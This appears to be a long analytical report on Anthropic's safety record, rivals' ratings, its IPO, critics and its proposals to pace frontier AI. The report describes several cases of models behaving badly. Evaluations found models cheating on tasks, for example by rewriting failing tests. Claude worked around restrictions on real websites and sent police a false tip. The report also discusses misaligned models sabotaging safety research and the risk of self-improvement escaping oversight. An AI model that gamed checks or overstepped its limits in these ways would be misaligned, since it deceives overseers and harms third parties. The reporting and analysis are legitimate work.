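| Main omission | Whether companies keep their promises | How a particular model behaves for customers | Most misuse and company conduct |

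Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings means very little. Stelling and colleagues averaged scores for four parts of risk management. Anthropic did better on governance and safeguards, while OpenAI did better on identifying and analysing risks, so different weights could easily have reversed the order.

Some differences within the scores are more informative. Anthropic got 90% for protecting employees who speak up, while OpenAI got 25%. Anthropic was also the only company that promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Someone deciding how much to trust a company's silence about its problems might care more about these protections than about the overall score.

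All the scores are low partly because SaferAI borrowed its standards from industries like aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would get only 51%, but it would beat Anthropic by 17 points. Copying would be an easy way for a challenger to look safe. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers already has the top score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

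The ratings also assess companies' documents without checking whether the companies follow them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped write.

SaferAI's 34% score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company dropped its duty to pause. Version 3.0 would probably lose points for dropping that duty and gain some for its Risk Reports and outside reviews. Even a small net loss could put OpenAI first.

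The Future of Life Institute's grades do reflect the change, because they use evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic came first overall and in five of six areas. OpenAI came first in the sixth, risk assessment, for its broader tests and its work with outside testers. The panel advised Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. No company got better than a C− for its plans to control AI that could threaten humanity's existence, the danger Anthropic talks about most.

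The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Two reviewers who strongly prefer Anthropic might be enough to produce its 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns buyers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

Mistral, which some European governments might still prefer because Washington would find it harder to switch off, came last.

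Gray Swan's results are the most awkward for Anthropic. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 41 times in every 1,000 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 times. A model cheats when it finds an improper way to make a task look finished. For example, a model asked to fix a program that fails a test might rewrite the test instead.

Cheating matters for both kinds of safety. It gives customers work that only looks correct, and a model that ignores the purpose of its instructions may become dangerous when it controls something more important than a test. Cheating is also common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

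A buyer who assumed that the developer with the best safety reputation had the most honest model would have been wrong on Gray Swan's test. But the results do not show that OpenAI is the safer company. Twenty-five scenarios can cover only a small part of what models do, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The results also provide little evidence about whether a developer would delay a dangerous model or protect its weights from thieves.

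Differences within one company can be even larger. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A bank should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, and test again when the supplier replaces that model.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. This happened during tests and during use by Anthropic's own staff. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

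In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

It is hard to know how much this should lower anyone's opinion of Anthropic, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year and publishes the 9 it finds, while another has 20 and publishes the 2 it finds. Buyers who compare the published numbers will choose the second, which will teach developers not to look for incidents.

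A few weeks before it sold shares, Anthropic published incidents that outsiders might never have noticed, and it deserves some credit for that. The incidents still count against it. A customer who gives Claude access to a payment system needs it to stop when it meets a restriction, and Claude often did not. The July incident also went unnoticed long enough to suggest that the company was not watching its tests closely.

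Outside testing is useful here because it does not depend on what the developer chooses to look for. Anthropic lists the AI Security Institute among the organisations it has worked with, but *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company declined to give the institute its latest model for testing in September 2026. A developer may have good reasons to refuse a particular test, but if it asks for trust because outsiders can check its work, it should explain those reasons.

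### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out three charges from the organisers:

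- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause alone.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several of the world's best-known mathematicians, campaigners for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development. Such a varied group is unlikely to share one motive. Some signers, like the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run their own AI companies and may have a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation.

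The second charge is true, but the statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is an unfair description of version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues single out that revision as one that Anthropic explained publicly and at length. "Quietly" better describes the 2024 footnote about careless rivals.

The lobbying charge has some support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz also thought it was perhaps no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A strict enough national rule might justify overriding state law, so people who sincerely want regulation could disagree about the bill.

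The first charge raises the hardest question. City AM's September report, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, quotes a spokesperson responding to similar criticism after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The spokesperson said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's risks. That reply addresses the complaint that Anthropic is careless, but the statement's main complaint is that the company is building something too dangerous for anyone to build this way.

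Amodei comes closer to an answer in his November essay, where he argues that many organisations can now build powerful AI, so how they build it matters enormously, and that developers can make the risks larger or smaller. He therefore wants laws that bind every developer, and lists steps that Anthropic has already taken on its own. This justifies building self-improving AI only if Anthropic's presence does more to make its rivals careful than to speed them up. The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence that it makes them more careful, but the retreat from pause pledges suggests that this effect can fade.

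A company can be safer than its competitors and still not be safe. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first, but with a grade of C+. The institute's chair, its chief executive and one of the seven experts on its panel all signed the statement, which is consistent with that grade. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough.

Other critics object that Anthropic pays too much attention to catastrophes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policies have neglected harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors and fraud. An insurer choosing a model to answer questions about claims might well agree with her.

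The statement singles out Anthropic, though its rivals are in the same race, on the grounds that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Anthropic's reputation therefore attracted criticism that it would have avoided by promising less. Investors did not seem to mind much. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its market value rose on the first day.

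### A checklist for buyers and officials

A buyer or official could ask the following questions about any developer. The answers are for Anthropic in early December 2026:

| Question | Anthropic |
|---|---|
| What has it promised beyond what the law requires? | To keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and to report on dated safety goals |
| Which promises still apply if a rival is careless? | Those protections and its Risk Reports, but not its duty to match careful rivals' delays |
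| Who outside the company can check? | Evaluators including METR now have access, but Anthropic declined a British government test in September |
| How does the exact model behave in someone else's tests? | Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and half as often as Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
| Does it find and report its own failures quickly? | It reports many that outsiders might have missed, but took two months over the false police tip |
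| What has caution cost it recently? | Its Pentagon business, and a delay of at least six weeks to its next model |

The answers cannot be combined into a single score because people need different things. A bank that wants to automate its customer letters should give most weight to how the model behaves and run the same test on its own letters. It might reasonably choose OpenAI based on the published figures.

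An official worried about catastrophic risks should care more about outside access and about promises that hold when rivals are careless. The official could ask Anthropic whether its evaluators may publish findings without its approval, and why it did not give its September model to the British institute.

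## Keeping the strategy going when the gap to the leader changes

A bank that trusts Anthropic in December 2026 gives up little capability by choosing it, because Anthropic's models are among the best available. If those models fell a year behind the leader's, the bank would have to decide whether its trust in Anthropic outweighed the gap, and Anthropic would have to decide how to respond.

### Options for a challenger that is falling behind

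The challenger could stop trying to catch the leader and concentrate on cautious buyers. Plenty of work doesn't need the strongest model. A hospital that uses AI to sort referral letters gains nothing from a model that can prove theorems, but it may pay well for one that keeps patients' records private. The challenger could then release models less often and test them for as long as it liked.

Training a model costs the same however many customers it has, so a company with a tenth of the leader's sales has to spend a much larger share of them on its next model or fall further behind. The leader can also offer the same cautious buyers stricter terms, as OpenAI did when it reminded businesses that it still offered zero data retention.

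Anthropic would find it especially hard to shrink. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and revenue from hospitals that use AI to sort letters will not cover it.

Another option is to spend more and catch up. Anthropic raised money easily while it was growing. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that the round valued the company at $965 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But the leader can spend more too, and buying computing power in a hurry is expensive. Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term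 computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A challenger that was losing customers would also find it harder to raise the money.

Relaxing safeguards is quicker and cheaper, and some safeguards should be relaxed, but doing so can recover only the time that safety work was taking. Suppose a challenger is eight months behind, and its precautions account for one of those months. If it drops them all, it will still be seven months behind, and cautious buyers will have no reason to choose it. The same month matters much more to a company that is two weeks behind, so the temptation to drop precautions is greatest when the gap is small. A struggling company that is far behind might still make the mistake of dropping its precautions, because its managers may not know how much of the gap those precautions caused.

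The remaining option is to ask governments to impose the same precautions on all developers, which could stop the leader from gaining an advantage by being careless. However, laws take years to pass, the leader may lobby against them, and a company that wants its faster competitor to slow down will look self-interested even if it is right.

### Anthropic's position since 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It used the model for safety research and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up competition. In March 2023 it released Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

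The delay probably hurt Anthropic a lot, since ChatGPT became famous within weeks. The benefit to everyone else is less clear, apart from a few months before the rush began. The model Anthropic held back was better than anything the public could use, but it was not the best in existence, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022.

Anthropic's early idea was to stay close to the frontier without leading. In a 2022 podcast interview, Amodei said the company shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than other organisations, and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the best. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, later said he had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic never published such a promise. In March 2024 it ended this approach in practice when it advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most common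 tests.

Two tests give a rough measure of the gap. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was the usual benchmark until about 2024. SWE-bench Verified measures how often a model can fix real software bugs. The revenue figures for December of each year are annualised (roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve), while those for 2026 are actual quarterly revenue.

| Period | Anthropic's models and the leader's | Revenue |
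|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Claude trained but unreleased; OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Almost none |
| 2023 | Claude 2 scores 78.5% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4 | About $100 million a year by December (OpenAI: about $2 billion) |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus reaches 86.8% in March; Claude 3.5 Sonnet then leads in coding | About $1 billion a year by December (OpenAI: about $6 billion) |
| 2025 | Lead on SWE-bench Verified changes hands: GPT-5 scores 74.9% in August, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.2% in September, Claude Opus 4.5 80.9% in November | About $9 billion a year by December (OpenAI: over $20 billion) |
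| January–June 2026 | Anthropic ahead in coding and business adoption | About $4.7 billion, then $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Anthropic's models do poorly against OpenAI's for a time | $17 billion |
| October–December 2026 | Anthropic among the leaders; next model delayed by at least six weeks | Not yet reported |

In early 2024 Anthropic's best model had still not matched the one OpenAI released in March 2023, which put the company about a year behind. At the end of 2023 it was earning about a twentieth as much as OpenAI, so its safety reputation was not making up for the gap. This is fairly weak evidence against the strategy, because the Responsible Scaling Policy was only a few months old and most buyers had never heard of Anthropic.

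Anthropic's revenue then grew about tenfold in 2024 and ninefold in 2025, as its models caught up and took the lead in coding. By early 2026, Anthropic was ahead on some measures. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about 6.6 hours. These estimates had huge margins of error. Anthropic's revenue also rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second.

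Growth fell to about 47% in the third quarter. Some slowdown is normal as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also fell, from $6.9 billion the quarter before to about $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts took away about $600 million, which accounts for less than half of the difference.

Mowshowitz attributes the slump to OpenAI's impressive Astra, users' dislike of three of Anthropic's Opus models, problems caused by the data retention rule for Fable, and possibly a summer dip in demand. The data retention rule was a safeguard, so Anthropic's caution was losing it sales while its models were relatively weak, which is when a challenger can least afford to lose them.

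Revenue still grew by almost half in three months, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. A short, partial gap slowed a trusted supplier's growth but did not drive its customers away. They may have stayed because they trusted the supplier or because switching was troublesome.

Anthropic has not fallen steadily further behind the leader for a long period since it established its reputation for safety. It was furthest behind when few people knew of it, and the gap in 2026 lasted only a few months. Its history is therefore not enough to tell whether trust would keep customers through a serious decline.

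### Whether buyers would stay with old models

More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. If customers chose Anthropic mainly for its carefulness, one might expect more of them to keep using older Claude models.

The figure does not mean that Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue if it stopped releasing models for six months. Many customers moved to a new Claude because it was available and switching took little effort, and some of them would have kept the old one for a while if there had been no new one. In Menlo's July 2025 survey, customers were six times as likely to have upgraded with the same supplier as to have changed supplier.

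In the best case, no customers leave during the delay. In the worst case, everyone who wants a newer model gets it from a competitor, and Anthropic keeps only the business that was already going to older models, which was less than $3.4 billion in the third quarter. These rough limits are very far apart, and the actual damage is somewhere between them. Even the $3.4 billion might overstate loyalty, because the data retention rule may have kept some customers on older models against their wishes.

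The 18 days of export controls in June 2026 were almost an experiment, because customers had to use Anthropic's older models or switch suppliers. Ramp's July figures show no mass departure. But the older models were still fairly recent, and customers will tolerate a lot for 18 days if they expect the controls to end. Customers who expected to wait a year might start switching in the first week.

In the earlier model of buyers' choices, the buyers who care least about safety leave first as the gap widens. Even the most cautious buyers leave once they need something the challenger's AI system cannot do.

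Programmers would probably leave early, since a stronger model can take over larger and harder jobs, and they can switch tools easily. That would hurt Anthropic, because much of its success came from coding. Banks that use Claude to summarise letters would probably stay longer, but they might ask for a lower price.

A good way to measure this would be to compare renewal rates for customers whose contracts end just before and just after a rival releases a much better model. If the rates are similar, trust or convenience is keeping customers. Comparing customers who can switch easily with those who can't would help to separate trust from convenience.

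### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic also has a non-financial reason to reject the smaller market. It thinks a careful company has to be among the developers of the strongest models to have much influence over how safe AI is.

Anthropic dropped its duty to pause partly for research reasons. Weak models can't deceive people very well, so a company that has only weak models can't learn much about preventing deception.

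The strategy is also meant to influence rivals. In his November essay, Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company can influence rivals this way only if candidates want to work there.

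One objection is that staying at the frontier means racing. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the race to the top works better from the lead but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". When Anthropic releases a better coding model, OpenAI has a reason to hurry its next one. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Holding back Claude in 2022 and refusing the Pentagon's terms are reasonable examples, but it is hard to tell whether such decisions slowed the industry more than Anthropic's releases sped it up.

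Any developer can argue that the world is safer with it in front. If five companies each believe this, all five will race, and at least four of them will be wrong. The argument also gives a company no point at which to stop, because there will nearly always be a less careful developer. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, after staking hundreds of billions of dollars on the answer.

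The argument may also be weaker than Anthropic needs it to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If so, a company that fell a year behind would still have plenty to study. It might miss dangers that appear only in the newest models, but outside evaluators with access to a rival's models could study some of those.

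Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have influenced OpenAI somewhat, even when Claude was much weaker than GPT-4. Rivals might not copy a third-place company's safety measure if it were more expensive than a policy. Still, Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent for companies that are not leading.

All this supports staying fairly close to the frontier, which was roughly the idea in 2022, but it doesn't require being first. A close second place is hard to hold on purpose. Developers don't know how good their rivals' unreleased models are, so a company that aims to be three months behind could easily end up nine months behind. It would also have to tell investors that it didn't intend to take the lead.

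### When AI speeds up AI research

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training a new base model for over a month while it improved its protection against theft of the weights. In its prospectus, the company told investors that such measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

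Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's precautions. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, and the shares sold for $83. Investors may have thought the precautions were worth the cost, or expected Anthropic to drop any that became too expensive.

Losing a month may soon set a developer back much further than it used to, because AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. More code does not necessarily mean proportionally more progress, since some of it may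 be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

Recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic also calls "closing the loop", would mean AI systems designing and building their own successors without people. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. The company says it has not achieved it yet.

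In early November Anthropic added a more worrying passage to the prospectus, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company disclosed that it had in the past failed to notice large increases in the speed of its own research until after they happened. It also said that, based on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, it might soon reach the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for dramatic progress driven by AI. Admitting that it missed important changes in its own laboratory is a poor way for the company to advertise carefulness, although the article notes that sceptics may see the passage as advertising because a prospectus is also meant to sell shares.

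Anthropic also said it did not plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if that became possible, and was considering writing this into its policy. Such a promise would be valuable, but it might put Anthropic at a severe disadvantage if a rival did not make it too.

Suppose a challenger is six months behind the leader and both make one unit of progress a month, so the leader is six units ahead. The leader's newest model then doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months the leader makes 12 units of progress and the challenger makes six, so the gap grows to 12 units. The challenger then has a model that doubles its own speed. It is still six months behind, but its model is now twice as far behind in ability, and buyers care about ability. If the leader's speed has doubled again in the meantime, the gap will keep growing.

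Caution likewise sets a developer back further when progress is faster. At double speed, a six-week pause for security means losing three units of progress instead of one and a half. A developer that insists on human review of each step might never reach the higher speed.

Trust probably could not make up for a gap that kept doubling. Cautious buyers might pass up a somewhat better coding assistant, but a drug company would find it hard to refuse a model that could do in a week what its trusted supplier's model could not do at all. Governments would have the same difficulty, especially if they thought a hostile state might get the stronger model.

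The gap might stay smaller because faster research still needs chips and electricity, which AI can't produce quickly. Competitors can also learn from published work and from using the leader's products.

Trust may also become more valuable as models become more powerful. A company can check the letters a model drafts, but if a model runs its payments or designs its chips, it may have no practical way to check everything, so it has to trust the model and its developer. In the buyer-choice model, the gap and the amount people would pay for safety would then both increase, and the challenger's prospects would depend on which grew faster.

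Self-improvement could also undermine a developer's safety work. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could damage that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic added that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. A developer in that position could become less safe without knowing it, and buyers would find out even later.

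### Asking everyone to slow down

If caution puts a developer at a disadvantage mainly because rivals can carry on, an obvious solution is to make the rivals slow down too. Anthropic made this case in June 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. Quartz (2026) quotes its warning that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". The proposal appeared within days of the company's confidential filing to sell shares. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that some critics doubted the company would slow down.

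In September, Amodei set out a three-step plan. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step and said that the second required the whole industry.

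Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so there would have been little to do with the time.

Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for a law. He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace development at the frontier. The evaluators matter most to a cautious company, because it has no reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have.

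A law requiring every developer to run the same tests would address the penalty for caution, because no developer would fall behind its rivals by spending, say, two months on them. But it would also remove part of the reward for caution. If the law made all developers equally safe, and buyers believed it, a challenger with a weaker model would have no safety advantage to make up for it.

The plan is therefore a poor one for a company that is well behind and cares only about sales, but it suits one that is level or ahead, or one that cares about the risk. Anthropic was not well behind by September 2026, so its support for the plan is weak evidence of whether it was motivated by sales or by concern about the risk.

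The details of a law that slows AI development would matter a lot to a challenger. If every developer had to wait 60 days between models, a company six months behind would stay six months behind. If the law instead held back any model above a certain level of ability until it passed a demanding test, the leader would have to stop first, and the others could catch up while it waited.

### The charge of regulatory capture

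Critics say Amodei is trying to get the government to protect his company. David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, the use of regulation to benefit the businesses it is supposed to control. He had already attacked the idea of such a plan in September. Sacks argued that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carries a blunter version, telling the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law has to be suspended "so you can form a cartel".

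Karpf objects for a different reason. He asks who should set the pace, and sees little reason to let the industry police itself when the company calling for a slowdown is in the lead. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Their support would make an agreement more effective, but one would also expect it if the rules suited the largest companies.

These measures might reduce competition. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them at the third-quarter rate, while a startup with $100 million in sales would spend half its revenue. A speed limit could also keep the leading companies ahead. And executives who are allowed to meet and agree on how fast to release models might find it easier to agree on prices.

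Amodei replies that Anthropic has long supported regulation even though this gets it accused of regulatory capture, and cites his July 2023 Senate testimony. Anthropic was far behind then, so it can't have been trying to protect a lead. But this only partly answers the accusation, since a trailing company may also gain from rules that slow the leader.

A better reply is that some of the rules would hurt Anthropic. If recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan, as Mowshowitz believes, a limit on how fast it could proceed would be a serious sacrifice. Lawmakers could deal with much of the remaining concern by applying the rules only to developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt small companies, and by having public officials set the limits instead of the companies.

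Sacks is right that any company may slow down by itself. Anthropic has done so, for at least six weeks, and could do more. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust rules might prevent companies from coordinating the kind of pause that Anthropic proposed in June. Government permission would therefore matter, because an agreement, unlike a lone pause, removes the fear of being overtaken.

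Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essays. The draft bill that leaked in October did not include his ideas on pacing. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill is usually a compromise, but thinks offering such a weak one as late as September was a very bad sign. Congressional offices may reasonably have judged what Anthropic would settle for more by the bill than by the essays.

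Cimino's explanation was fair in October, a month after the first essay, but it will be less convincing if Anthropic still hasn't produced a text in the spring. For now there is little sign of a law. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* on 1 December that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.
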